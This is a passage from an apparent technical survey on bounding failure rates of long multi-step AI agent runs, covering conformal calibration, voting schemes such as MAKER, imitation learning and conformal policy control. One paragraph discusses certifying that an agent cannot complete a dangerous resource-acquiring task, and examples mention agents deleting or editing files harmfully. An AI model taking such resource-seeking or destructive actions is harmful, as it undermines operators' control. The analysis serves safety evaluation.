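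Li avoids this by subtracting only the overlaps along a spanning tree, a set of links that connects all the steps without forming a loop. Three steps need two links, so the bound is 15% − 2 × 3% = 9%, which here equals the true rate. In general,

P(run fails) ≤ (sum of all error rates) − (sum of the overlaps along the tree).

The bound is valid because it counts every failed run at least once. The first sum counts a run with errors at j steps j times, and the overlap terms subtract it at most j − 1 times, because a tree has at most j − 1 links among those j steps. Any spanning tree gives a valid bound, and the tree with the largest total overlap gives the lowest bound.

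No formula based only on error rates for single steps and pairs of steps can give the exact risk of three or more steps. Li constructs two cases in which each of three steps is wrong in half of all runs, and each pair is wrong together in 27% of runs. In one case 73% of runs fail, and in the other 96%. The spanning-tree bound gives 96% for both, and with three steps, no tighter upper limit is possible from this information.

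Overlap lowers the risk only if a single error is enough to make the run fail. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider the reverse case, where an agent does harm only if it completes every milestone of a dangerous task, such as acquiring resources. Suppose a hidden factor lets the agent succeed at everything in 5% of its campaigns and at nothing in the rest. It then completes each of two milestones in 5% of campaigns, but it also completes both in 5%, rather than the 0.25% expected if the milestones were independent.

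Their certificate therefore requires a limit on the agent's chance of success after every possible history, and tests from prepared starting points cannot confirm such a limit. The number of attempts it covers also depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. If the limit holds and every failure sends the agent back to the start, ten failed tests at each of four milestones are enough to certify, with 97.5% confidence, that it has at most a 1% chance of completing the task in 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, the same tests cover only ten attempts.

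### Li's results

Li tested six open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on two public datasets. Li tested the full chain only on denial-of-service attacks from one dataset and probes, which scan a network for weaknesses, from the other. These tests therefore don't measure how often the chain would mistake normal traffic for an attack. The experiments used only two-step chains, so Li's results for longer chains are mathematical rather than experimental.

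With a total error budget of 10%, both answer sets contained the right answer in 92.7% of runs on average, above the 90% target. The rate was 95.2% for probes and 90.3% for denial-of-service attacks, almost exactly the 90.25% expected if each step had an independent 5% chance of error. The failure rate on probes was 5.2 percentage points below the limit. Only about 2 of those points came from both steps failing on the same runs, and the rest came from each step missing less often than its budget allowed. One of the 12 combinations of model and dataset reached only 89.4%, which is consistent with the guarantee because the guarantee holds on average over calibration sets.

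Almost every answer set held either one label or none. Most misses were therefore empty sets, and an agent that acts only when exactly one option remains would pass those cases to a person. Li did not calculate how often the whole chain would hand a case over. For models this accurate, a smaller budget might even reduce handovers, because it would let more options in and fill some of the empty sets.

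The correlation between errors at the two steps depended on the task. It was close to zero for denial-of-service attacks with all six models, and ranged from 0.15 to 0.78 for probes. Li originally found an average of 0.78 across all tests because, in the first version of the experiment, the second step's label was a fixed renaming of the first step's category in all 20,958 samples. An error in one was therefore automatically an error in the other. The average fell to 0.30 once the second step became a separate task.

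To find out why some correlation remained, Li paired the first step of one model with the second step of another. For probes, the correlation was 0.51 whether the two steps used the same model or different ones, and it disappeared when Li shuffled the samples between steps. Some traffic records are hard for every model. Using a different model at one step would therefore preserve both the overlap and its benefit.

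Measuring the overlap well enough to use it took far more data than calibration did. Li calibrated the thresholds on 500 or 150 records, depending on the dataset, and then audited the finished chain on 3,500 or 1,376 others. The most direct audit counts the runs in which either step failed and computes an upper confidence limit for that rate. The limit averaged 8.6%, which is 13.7% below the union bound's 10%, but it was 10% or higher in five of the 12 combinations. In an earlier audit with only 397 or 109 records, the limit averaged 12.4%, which is higher than the 10% that the union bound gives without an audit. The guarantees also differ, because the union bound's 10% is an average over possible calibration sets, while the audit's limit applies, with 95% confidence, to the particular chains that Li calibrated.

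Li's modular method instead separately estimates the error rate of each step and how often both steps' errors overlap. Each of the three estimates needs its own safety margin, so the limit was only 0.6% lower than the union bound. Anyone who can measure the overlap between two steps can also count failed runs directly, so a chain this short doesn't need the modular method. The method could be useful for a longer chain if auditors have records for pairs of steps but not for complete runs.

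None of these limits held when the traffic changed. Li calibrated the first step on one dataset and applied it to the other without adjustment. In each of the 12 tests, the answer sets missed the right category for all 2,000 records. In one direction of transfer between the datasets, two of the models still ranked the right category first for 77% to 78% of the records, but with less confidence than on familiar traffic. For one of the other models, a category needed a probability of at least 98.8% to stay in the set, and the right one never got more than 86.6%. At least 96% of the answer sets in each test were empty, so an operator could have noticed the problem without knowing any of the right answers.

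### How many examples a budget needs

The minimum calibration set described earlier is 1/α − 1 examples for an error limit of α. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes 1,000 examples as sufficient for most purposes. That is enough for a chain of ten steps with a total error budget of 1%, but an eleventh step would raise the minimum to 1,099.

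For the 5,000-step runs in the earlier example, splitting a 1% budget equally across the steps requires about 500,000 labelled decisions. A 1% limit on whole runs requires 99 runs, which contain 495,000 decisions. The two totals are close for any long run. If m steps share a budget of α equally, the split requires at least m/α − 1 decisions, while calibration on whole runs requires m(1/α − 1), only m − 1 fewer.

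This comparison assumes that a single pool of decisions can calibrate every step. In a pipeline like Li's, each step makes a different kind of decision and needs its own examples, but each run supplies only one example per step. Calibrating 5,000 such steps separately would therefore take about 500,000 labelled runs instead of 99.

Even for whole runs, a calibration set of 99 is a bare minimum. The threshold is then the highest of the 99 scores. The true failure rate varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about one percentage point, which is as large as the limit.

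### Runs of unknown length

An equal split also requires the designer to know the maximum number of steps in advance. Statisticians who test an open-ended series of hypotheses face the same difficulty, and one solution is alpha-spending. As *Online control of the familywise error rate* (2019) describes it, each test receives a fixed fraction of the total budget, and the fractions form an infinite sequence that adds up to 1. For an agent, one such schedule gives step t a budget of

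α_t = 6α / (π²t²).

The sum of 1/t² over all steps is π²/6, so the budgets never add up to more than α, no matter when the run ends. The table shows the budget at a given step for a total of 1%, and the number of labelled examples that split conformal prediction needs before it can exclude an option at that step.

| Step | Budget | Labelled examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61% | 164 |
| 10 | 61 in a million | about 16,000 |
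| 100 | 0.61 in a million | 1.6 million |
| 5,000 | 0.24 in a billion | 4.1 billion |

With 500,000 labelled examples for each step, the agent could exclude options only up to step 55. After that, it would have to ask about every choice. *Dynamic Algorithms for Online Multiple Testing* (2020) discusses the corresponding problem in statistics, "alpha-death", in which the error levels become so small that the tests can no longer reject anything.

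Budgets can also shrink more slowly. *Online Control of the Family-wise Error Rate (FWER) for Multi-stage Platform Trials* (2026), on medical trials that test a series of hypotheses over time, mentions fractions proportional to 1/t^1.6, which would extend the agent's limit from step 55 to step 122. The paper warns that later tests still have little power under such schedules. An equal split works much better if the designer is willing to stop every run at 5,000 steps, because it gives the last step more than 8,000 times the budget in the table.

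### One threshold for the worst step

Calibrating on whole runs avoids splitting the budget, but it requires a single score for each run. *PASC* (Kotte, 2026) uses the worst step's score, which is the highest score of any right answer in the run. If all steps share one threshold, every set in a run contains the right answer exactly when this score is no higher than the threshold. The method records this score for each calibration run and applies the usual conformal rule to the recorded scores. If the runs are exchangeable, at most a share α of new runs will contain a miss, however the errors within a run are related.

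The drawback is that the hardest step in a run determines the threshold for all the others. If most long runs include a moment when the model gives the right action a probability of only 1%, the threshold must admit options with that probability at every step, and the agent will ask often. The method also needs scores for every step from the same calibration runs. Li recommends it whenever those scores are available and intends the modular method for chains whose parts come from different suppliers or record only whether each step passed.

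Kotte tested the joint threshold on a pipeline that finds names in news text, links each to an entry in a knowledge base and assigns it one of 18 types. With a 10% budget, 96.4% of test sentences were within the threshold at all three steps, compared with 93.4% when the budget was split equally and 86.5% when each step was allowed the full 10%. The answer sets had the same average size in all three cases. With a 20% budget, however, the joint threshold reached 76.6%, short of the 80% target, while the equal split reached 88.7%.

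Kotte attributes the reversal at 20% to a flatter distribution of scores, but this cannot explain a shortfall below the target because the guarantee holds for any distribution. The calibration and test sentences were probably not exchangeable. With a 10% budget, the name-finding step alone covered 86.0% of the test sentences, which rose to an average of 90.2% when Kotte pooled the two sets and split them at random. Kotte also calculated the scores from each model's top answer instead of the right answer, so the percentages measure how often every step was confident enough rather than correct.

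Kotte's pipeline runs its steps in a fixed order. Ren and colleagues, discussed later, apply the same idea to a robot whose actions change what it sees next.

### Cascades in which one model answers

Adding steps to a chain creates more opportunities for error, but not every multi-stage system works this way. In a cascade, a small model tries each question first and passes it to a larger one if its confidence is too low. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades*, built one from three models with 3, 9 and 14 billion parameters. At most one stage accepts an answer to each question, so no error can come from two stages, and the total error rate is exactly the sum of the stages' contributions.

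This works only if each stage's contribution is measured as a share of all questions. If a stage accepts 10 of 100 questions and gets 2 wrong, its error rate on the answers it accepts is 20%, but it adds only 2 percentage points to the cascade's error rate.

Sun and colleagues give each stage a share of the total budget and check the stage on separate data. A stage that wrongly accepts m answers in a set of n questions passes if (m + 1)/(n + 1) is no more than its share. A stage with a share below 1/(n + 1) therefore fails even if it makes no errors, which is the same data requirement as before. The researchers used 318 to 384 questions per stage, so the smallest share that could pass was about 0.3%.

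The budgets in their tests were far larger. The main comparison allowed the cascade to accept wrong answers on up to 45% of all questions, and it passed on all three benchmarks. The smallest total budgets at which it passed were 30% for grade-school mathematics, 35% for general knowledge and 40% for everyday reasoning. Splitting the budget among the stages contributed to the failures at smaller budgets. On the mathematics questions with a total budget of 25%, the three stages' results added up to 18.2%, but the cascade failed because the last stage's result was 3.12%, above its 3.07% share of the budget.

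If any stage fails its check, the system switches to a fallback policy chosen in advance. The guarantee counts the fallback's answers as error-free even when they are wrong, and does the same for questions on which no stage is confident enough. The second exception hardly affected the main results, since it applied to only 3 of 300 mathematics questions and to none on the other two benchmarks. The 9-billion-parameter model on its own was more accurate and cheaper than the cascade on all three benchmarks, although it had no guarantee.

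## A million-step task completed by voting on every step

Li took each model's error rate as given and divided a budget accordingly. Another approach is to lower the error rate of every step until a very long run is likely to succeed. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) did this with a system called MAKER, which completed 1,048,575 dependent steps without a mistake.

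The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the solution, so 20 disks take 2²⁰ − 1 moves, or about a million. Language models that write out the whole solution at once usually fail beyond five or six disks, which take 31 and 63 moves. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short computer program solves the puzzle easily. They chose it to test whether language models can follow a very long procedure without making a mistake.

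### One move per call

MAKER makes fresh calls to the model for every move. The prompt contains the rules, the position of all the disks and the previous move. It also gives a procedure that works for any even number of disks, which is to alternate between moving the smallest disk one peg clockwise and making the only legal move with another disk. The model returns a move and the resulting position, and both go into the next prompt. Because the prompt includes only the most recent move, a long history can't distract the model, and errors can't lead to later errors in the way described above.

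MAKER discards any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format and asks again. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones.

The system keeps sampling answers to the same step until one answer leads every other by k votes. With k = 3, the step is decided if the first three answers match. If one of the three differs, the leading answer needs two more votes in a row to win 4 to 1.

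### Why a small lead is enough

Let p be the chance that a sampled answer is right. Voting does worst when all wrong answers are identical, because their votes then all count toward one alternative. In that case, with each sample, the right answer's lead rises by one with probability p and falls by one with probability 1 − p, until it reaches k or −k. This is the gambler's ruin problem, in which two players bet one coin at a time until one has none left.

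To find the chance that the right answer wins, pair each sequence of votes that it wins with the mirror image, in which right and wrong votes trade places. A winning sequence with j wrong votes has j + k right ones, so its probability is pʲ⁺ᵏ(1 − p)ʲ. The mirror image has probability pʲ(1 − p)ʲ⁺ᵏ. The first is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as the second, whatever j is, so the same ratio holds for all winning sequences together. Hence

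P(right answer wins) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

Only the lead matters, so a vote of 10 to 7 is as strong as a vote of 3 to 0. If p is 0.99, a single answer has odds of 99 to 1 of being right, and an answer with a lead of three has odds of 99³ to 1, or about 970,000 to 1.

The product formula then gives the chance of a flawless run. The table shows it for 1,048,575 steps and p = 0.99.

| Lead k | Wrong decisions per million steps | Chance of a flawless run | Average votes per step |
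|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | practically zero | 1.0 |
| 2 | 102 | practically zero | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1.03 | 34% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 98.9% | 4.1 |
| 5 | 0.0001 | 99.99% | 5.1 |

Each extra vote of lead divides the error rate by about 99, so a run 99 times as long needs a lead only one vote larger. The required lead therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. For a run of s steps and an acceptable run failure rate of δ, the union bound shows that it is enough to choose

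k ≥ ln(s/δ) / ln(p/(1 − p)).

With δ at 5% and a million steps, the lead k has to be 4 if p is 0.99, 8 if p is 0.9, and 42 if p is 0.6. The average number of votes per step is about k/(2p − 1), or 4, 10 and 210. If p is 0.5 or less, no lead is large enough.

The method also depends on short steps, because two answers count as the same only if they match exactly, and answers with many moves would rarely match.

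### The evidence from one run

Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues measured the error rates of several models on a sample of steps and estimated the cost of a 95% chance of success with each. They chose gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that was thousands of dollars cheaper for the task than the other proprietary models. It needed a lead of three votes, which by the formula implies an error rate of at most 0.36% per answer. Each step took at least three answers, so the run took over 3.1 million calls.

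Every move was correct. The number of undecided steps fell exponentially with each round of voting, as the formula predicts. The run would also have been flawless under a weaker rule that accepts the first answer to get three votes.

This success was measured, but in only one run, so the true success rate could be as low as 5% at 95% confidence. Showing with the same confidence that at most 1% of runs fail would take 299 flawless runs in a row.

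The 95% target comes from the formula and holds only if the formula's assumptions do, so voting gives no distribution-free guarantee. A million-step run has a 95% chance of success if each decision has an error rate of about 5 in 100 million. Meyerson and colleagues tested gpt-4.1-mini on 10,000 steps, far too few to measure error rates that low, and used the formula to extrapolate to them.

### Steps on which most votes are wrong

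The formula also assumes that p is the same at every step. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), which proposes step-by-step voting for business tasks, assumes that errors are independent because each call uses a different random seed. Different seeds make the votes independent draws from the model's answers to a given prompt. But if a step's prompt misleads the model, most draws will be wrong, and adding votes will only make the wrong answer more likely to win.

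Suppose that a million-step task contains ten steps on which the model is right 40% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. Without voting, it gets all ten right about once in 10,000 runs. If voting on each step continues until one answer leads by three votes, the chance falls to one in 2.6 million, and with a lead of four votes it falls to one in 67 million. Even if the model were right exactly half the time on those steps, it would get all ten right in one run out of 1,024, whatever the lead. Ten steps hardly change the average error rate, and a random test of 10,000 steps has about a 90% chance of including none of them.

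To look for shared errors, Meyerson and colleagues ran gpt-4.1-mini twice on the same 10,000 steps, and it got no step wrong both times. This is weak evidence that the errors are independent. At an error rate of 0.36%, independent votes would produce only 0.13 double errors on average in that sample, and finding none is also compatible with about 300 in the full puzzle. In the full run, if the researchers accepted long answers and repaired faulty formatting, the first two votes were both wrong on more steps than independence would predict. Discarding the long and badly formatted answers removed some of these double errors.

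Step 10,241 took 18 votes. In the wrong answers that the paper prints, the model read the list of disks on one peg from the wrong end. Two of these answers gave the same illegal move but recorded the resulting position differently, so MAKER counted their votes separately. The right answer eventually won, and its lead grew when the researchers drew more samples.

Other puzzles have many more such steps. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) applied one-step calls and a three-vote lead to Checkers Jumping, in which two rows of n pieces swap places along a line in (n + 1)² − 1 moves. The prompt also included the winning strategy. OpenAI's o4-mini completed 76% of runs with 11 pieces on each side, 16% with 12 and none with 13, although 13 pieces take only 195 moves. GPT-5.2 completed every run with 14 pieces, none with 15 and 96% with 16, so length alone cannot explain the failures.

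The cause was a small number of steps that the models got wrong more than half the time, while they made almost no errors on the rest. The models mostly chose the right move but miscounted long rows of identical pieces when writing down the new position. The disks in the Towers of Hanoi are numbered, which makes this mistake less likely. With up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% at every step, which supports Meyerson and colleagues' explanation of why voting worked on that puzzle.

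*Odds Law* (2026) gives the general condition for voting to work. As the number of voters grows, the chance that a majority is wrong approaches the share of situations in which each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. If shared influences still leave every voter more than 50% likely to be right, voting still works, but more voters are needed.

Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, work through a simple case in which all votes on a step are copies of one answer with probability ρ, and independent otherwise. If a single answer is wrong with probability ε, no number of votes can bring the error rate below

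ρε.

With ε at 1%, a 95% chance of a flawless million-step run would require ρ to be below about 5 in a million.

Votes from different models might share fewer errors. Pushkin and Abbé found that the hard steps in Checkers Jumping differed considerably from model to model, and suggested combining models, but did not test this. But on another task, in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. The vote may have done worse partly because weaker models counted equally. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which studies models that judge other models' answers, reports that errors are about as correlated between judges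 from different companies as between judges from the same one.

### What each step has to know

A fresh call for each step also needs a prompt containing everything relevant from the past. In the Towers of Hanoi, the positions of the disks and the previous move are enough. Most work has no such compact description, so each call has to leave notes for the next. Anchan and Sen show that voting cannot make up for information missing from the notes. If one handoff in 100,000 lost something essential, a million-step run would have about ten such losses on average, and only about one run in 22,000 would succeed.

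The researchers also tested handoffs on a less regular task, in which gpt-oss-20b kept the running balance of an account. Some transactions canceled or released earlier ones and identified them only by number, so the model had to find the amount in the history or in a note. The researchers compared one continuous run with a chain of fresh agents that each handled five transactions. The chain was more accurate at 20, 50 and 100 transactions. They had predicted this by separately measuring how much the model declined with longer context and how much information was lost in handoffs. At these lengths, a handoff can lose far more information than a million-step run could tolerate.

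More context can also help with hard steps. GPT-5.2 made the hardest of the 255 moves in 15-piece Checkers Jumping correctly in 50% of samples when it started at that move. Starting one move earlier and continuing through the hard move raised this to 74%, and starting two moves earlier raised it to 100%.

Pushkin and Abbé built a method called LEAD on this effect. It first samples several one-step answers and accepts them if they all agree. Otherwise, it samples sequences of eight moves that start from the current position and the one before, discards any that contradict the moves already made, and takes a vote on the next step. With 13 pieces, o4-mini completed 76% of runs with LEAD and none with ordinary voting, but LEAD used almost five times as many tokens. LEAD still accepts a wrong answer if the first-round votes are unanimous. To make this less likely for GPT-5.2 with 17 pieces, they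 raised the number of first-round votes to 70, and the model then completed 80% of runs.

The remaining requirement is a known plan. *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), Cognizant's own account of MAKER, describes the result as the execution of such a plan and names planning and generating ideas as the next step. Meyerson and colleagues made a first attempt with multiplication, where agents had to break each problem into parts themselves and other agents voted on the proposed ways to split the problem and on the answers. The system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. Each multiplication problem still has one right answer that votes can converge on. For tasks such as writing a report, where many different next steps would be acceptable, MAKER would need a way to decide which answers count as the same vote. Meyerson and colleagues suggest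 using a language model for this, which would add another source of error at every step.

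## Agents whose choices change the data: imitation learning and conformal policy control

Meyerson and colleagues could test a model on a random sample of steps because they knew in advance which positions a correct run would visit. But most agents affect the situations they face later. If a programming agent deletes a configuration file at step 20, it takes every later step in a project without that file, and calibration data from careful programmers may not include any project like that.

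A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. If the calibration data come from one policy and the agent follows another, the old and new decisions are no longer exchangeable, even if the tasks and the software stay the same.

Adjusting an agent based on its own calibration can cause such a shift. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, give an example in which a controller must keep a quantity x at or above zero. Its model has the direction of control reversed, so a positive input raises x in the model but lowers it in reality. The calibration policy always applies the same negative input, which makes x rise, so every calibration run is safe. Conformal prediction on these runs gives a bound r on the model's error. A new controller then uses r as its safety margin, so it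 applies an input of at least r whenever x reaches zero. This pushes x below zero, with a model error of at least twice the calibrated bound.

### The cost of copying an expert

Early work on this problem came from imitation learning, where a program learns a task from an expert's demonstrations. The simplest method, behavior cloning, trains the program to predict the expert's action in each recorded situation. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the total loss from the program's mistakes can grow with the square of the run's length.

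Let ε be the learner's error rate, averaged over the T steps of the expert's runs, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Until its first mistake, the learner is in the same situations as the expert. By the union bound, the chance that it makes a first mistake at all is at most Tε. After that, it may be in situations that the demonstrations never covered, where ε says nothing about its error rate. At worst it pays the full cost at every remaining step, which is at most T in total. Compared with the expert,

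extra cost ≤ Tε × T = T²ε.

For T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the limit is 10. The extra cost reaches this limit if all the mistakes come at the first step, because the learner then goes wrong immediately in 10% of runs and incurs extra cost at all 100 steps. If a first mistake is equally likely at every step, about half the run remains on average when it happens, so the extra cost is about 5. If each mistake affected only one step, the extra cost would be 0.1. Doubling the run to 200 steps raises the extra cost to 0.2 if each mistake affects one step, but to about 19 if it affects the rest of the run.

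Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite Kääriäinen's example of a model that predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. The model errs 0.1% of the time when the previous item is correct. When it has to use its own previous output instead, one error leads to more, and it averages 4.7 errors per 100 items.

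### Errors before and after the first

Only the cost grows with the square of the run's length. The chance that a run contains any mistake is still at most Tε, or 10% in the example, because this chance depends only on situations that the agent reaches before its first mistake.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove an exact version of this argument. Suppose the expert acts, and the learner only picks the action it would take in each situation. The chance that they disagree at least once is the same as when the learner acts and the expert only picks, because the two kinds of run can differ only after the first disagreement.

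An evaluator can therefore estimate, without letting an agent act, how often it will make at least one error. If the agent disagrees with the expert at least once in 80 of 1,000 recorded runs, about 8% of its own runs should contain a disagreement. For the same reason, calibration on correct histories can support a guarantee that few runs will contain any error.

The recorded runs must come from tasks of the same kind and length, since Zhao found that models made more mistakes in the first half of a long task than when given the same steps on their own. Disagreements with the expert must also be real errors, because even a perfect copy of an expert who switches freely between two equally good actions will often disagree with the expert.

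Histories without errors give no information about what happens after an error. In the earlier calculation from *Locating Hidden Failures*, the share of runs with an error depended only on the error rate after a correct step. The much higher rate after a wrong step affected only how many errors followed. An operator who counts any error as a failure therefore doesn't need to know the rate after a wrong step, but one who allows the agent to recover needs data from runs that have already gone wrong, including how much damage the errors do.

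### Asking the expert about the learner's own situations

Ross and colleagues collect such data with a method called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It first trains a policy on the expert's demonstrations. The policy then carries out the task, and the expert gives the right action for every situation the policy reaches, including those that follow its mistakes. DAgger adds these examples to the earlier data, trains a new policy on all of it, and repeats. At the end, it keeps the policy that does best on validation data.

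The benefit depends on how costly a mistake is to repair. Let ε now be the error rate in the learner's own situations, and let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Then

extra cost ≤ uTε.

To see why, suppose the expert takes over the last step of the learner's run, then the last two, and so on until the expert does everything. Each change replaces one of the learner's decisions. That matters only if the two would have acted differently, which has an average probability of ε, and the learner's action then adds at most u to the total loss. Over all T changes, the expected difference is therefore at most Tεu.

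In the example with 100 steps and a 0.1% error rate, the limit is 0.3 if the expert can always repair a mistake at a cost of 3. If a mistake can ruin the rest of the run, as deleting the only copy of a database might, u can be as large as T, and the limit is T²ε again. The expert's answers may still make such a mistake rarer, but they don't reduce the damage when it happens.

DAgger guarantees that, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to T, at least one of the trained policies has an error rate close to the lowest that any single policy could have achieved on the collected situations. This is weaker than guaranteeing a small ε. The remaining gap is proportional to 1/T per step, which allows a constant number of extra mistakes per run, so this result alone cannot guarantee a low run failure rate. The result also assumes unlimited data in each round. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey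 of robot learning, notes that DAgger's bounds do not guarantee performance with finite data.

The main burden falls on the expert, who would have to give a million answers over 1,000 rounds, even with only one 1,000-step run per round. A variant called ThriftyDAgger asks for help only when a situation looks new (several trained policies disagree) or risky (the estimated chance of completing the task is low). *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) describes the original scheme for language-model agents, with a teacher policy replacing the expert.

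DAgger also has to let an imperfect learner make mistakes during training. That is acceptable in the racing and platform games on which Ross and colleagues tested it, but dangerous where errors are irreversible. The theory of mentors, covered later, deals with agents that can ask a mentor before they act.

### Conditions that remove or worsen the penalty

Querying the expert does not always remove the quadratic penalty. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that without further assumptions, no algorithm can avoid it in the worst case, even if the learner can query an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation. DAgger does better only when recovering from a mistake adds little loss.

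Foster and colleagues found conditions under which behavior cloning has no length penalty, even without such questions. Earlier analyses bounded the average error per step and then multiplied it by the number of steps. Foster and colleagues instead bound the probability that the learner disagrees with the expert at any point in a run. They train the learner with the logarithmic loss, which adds up −log of the probability that the learner gives to each of the expert's actions. Over a run, this sum is −log of the probability that the learner would make all the expert's choices in those situations, so minimizing it fits the learner to whole runs.

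Let n be the number of demonstrated runs, N the number of candidate policies, and R the largest possible difference in total cost between two runs. For an expert who never varies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

extra cost ≤ 8R ln(2N/δ) / n.

The run length T does not appear in the bound. If each run either succeeds or fails, R is 1. In that case, with a million candidate policies and δ at 5%, about 14,000 demonstrated runs are enough to keep the learner's failure rate within one percentage point of the expert's, whether the runs have 100 steps or 10,000.

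The candidates must include the expert's own policy, and the learner must use the same parameters at every step. If it learns a separate rule for each step, ln N grows with T. If costs add up over the run, R also grows with T, and together they make the penalty quadratic in T again. In tests on a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider, the gap between learner and expert did not grow with the length of the run.

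Noise in the demonstrations can make the penalty grow exponentially with the length of the run. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) considers an expert who acts randomly on a fraction η of steps, and a learner that should match the expert without the noise. For runs of T steps, the number of demonstrations required grows roughly as (1 − η)^−T. At 1% noise, this factor is 2.7 for 100 steps and 23,000 for 1,000 steps, because hardly any of the longer runs are free of noise.

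If the learner can ask the teacher about the situations it encounters, the requirement grows only polynomially with T. A noisy answer then affects one training example without pushing the run off course. In experiments on modular addition and grade-school mathematics, language models trained this way did much better than models trained by behavior cloning when the teacher was noisy.

When actions are continuous, such as steering angles, the learner almost never matches the expert exactly. Nearly every run therefore departs from the expert's at the first step, and the first-error argument is no help. The outcome depends on whether small deviations shrink or grow. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that these deviations can grow exponentially with the length of the run, even in systems where disturbances die out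 on their own.

The proof uses two systems, each with an expert policy that keeps it stable. The learner cannot tell from the demonstrations which system it faces, and each expert policy would destabilize the other system. Applying no control would keep both systems stable, but it would be a poor imitation of the expert. In a simulation of such a system, applying no control eventually led to smaller errors than any of the learned policies.

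The result applies to learners whose actions are a smooth function of the current state, with at most simple random noise. It does not cover policies that commit to several actions at once, known as action chunking, and it no longer holds if the demonstrations are spread widely enough. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies action chunking and wider demonstrations as remedies. But Simchowitz and colleagues show that if the system is unstable, no method that learns only from demonstrations avoids exponential growth in error in the worst case. These are worst cases, and the walking robot in Foster and colleagues' tests also had continuous actions.

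### A limit on departures from a safe policy

Imitation learning is meant to make the agent competent in the situations it will reach. Prinster and colleagues instead start with a policy whose risk is already acceptable and limit how far a new policy may depart from it. Their method, conformal policy control, relies on the agent's ability to calculate how likely each policy is to choose an action, even if it cannot predict the action's consequences.

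Suppose a programming agent can edit either the original file or a copy. The safe policy usually edits the copy, while a policy optimized for speed tends to edit the original.

| Action | Safe policy | Optimized policy | Ratio | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the copy | 90% | 40% | 0.44 | 2% |
| Edit the original | 10% | 60% | 6 | 30% |

The safe policy causes harm in 4.8% of cases. To estimate the optimized policy's risk from the safe policy's records, we multiply each recorded loss by the likelihood ratio, which is the action's probability under the optimized policy divided by its probability under the safe policy. This ratio is 6 for edits of the original and 0.44 for edits of the copy. The average of the weighted losses is 18.8%, which is exactly the optimized policy's risk.

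If the user accepts a 10% risk, the optimized policy is too dangerous. Conformal policy control creates a compromise by capping the ratio at a value β. The new probability of each action is proportional to

min(optimized probability, β × safe probability).

A very low cap reproduces the safe policy, and a very high cap reproduces the optimized policy. In the example, a cap of 1.6 leaves the copy at 40% and lowers the original to 16%. Rescaling these probabilities to sum to 100% gives 71% and 29%, and the risk is then exactly 10%.

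The agent can use rejection sampling to avoid calculating the rescaled probabilities, which would be impossible with billions of possible actions. It draws an action from the optimized policy, always accepts an edit of the copy, and accepts an edit of the original with probability 0.16 / 0.60, or about 27%. After a rejection, it draws again. On average, it accepts 56 of 100 proposals, 40 for the copy and 16 for the original, which is the required ratio. When the cap is low, drawing from the safe policy is usually more efficient.

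In practice, the chances of harm are unknown, so the method chooses the cap β from calibration data. It tries caps in increasing order, starting near the safe policy. For each cap, it computes the weighted average of the recorded losses and adds the largest possible loss B for the new case, with the largest weight that case could have. It stops when the total exceeds the tolerance α and uses the previous cap.

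Ordinary conformal risk control requires that losses never rise with more caution. The order of the search removes this requirement. The cap changes how often the agent edits the original but not whether an edit does harm, and the average risk can rise and fall as the cap increases. The search accepts a cap only if every lower cap has passed, so it cannot skip a dangerous range to reach a setting that happens to look safe.

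This still leaves a small gap, because the chosen cap depends on the calibration data. Let s be the average relative change in the cap when one data point replaces another. Prinster and colleagues prove that

expected loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α) × s.

With a tolerance of 20%, a maximum loss of 1 and an s of 5%, the limit is 24%. The proof requires the agent's policy to change smoothly with the cap, which the formula for the capped policy ensures. It does not require smoothness from the environment.

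### Three experiments

The first experiment tested a related extension of conformal risk control, without a changing policy. Prinster and colleagues split GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to nearly 5,000 medical questions into separate claims and removed those with low confidence scores. The loss was the share of the remaining claims that were false. A stricter threshold can raise this share, for example by removing a true claim and leaving a false one. At 20 targets from 0.5% to 10%, the average share of false claims stayed at or below the target, and the method kept at least as many true claims as the two alternatives. The theorem for this extension does not strictly cover the test, because the theorem requires a loss that changes smoothly with the threshold, and the share of false claims jumps whenever a claim is removed.

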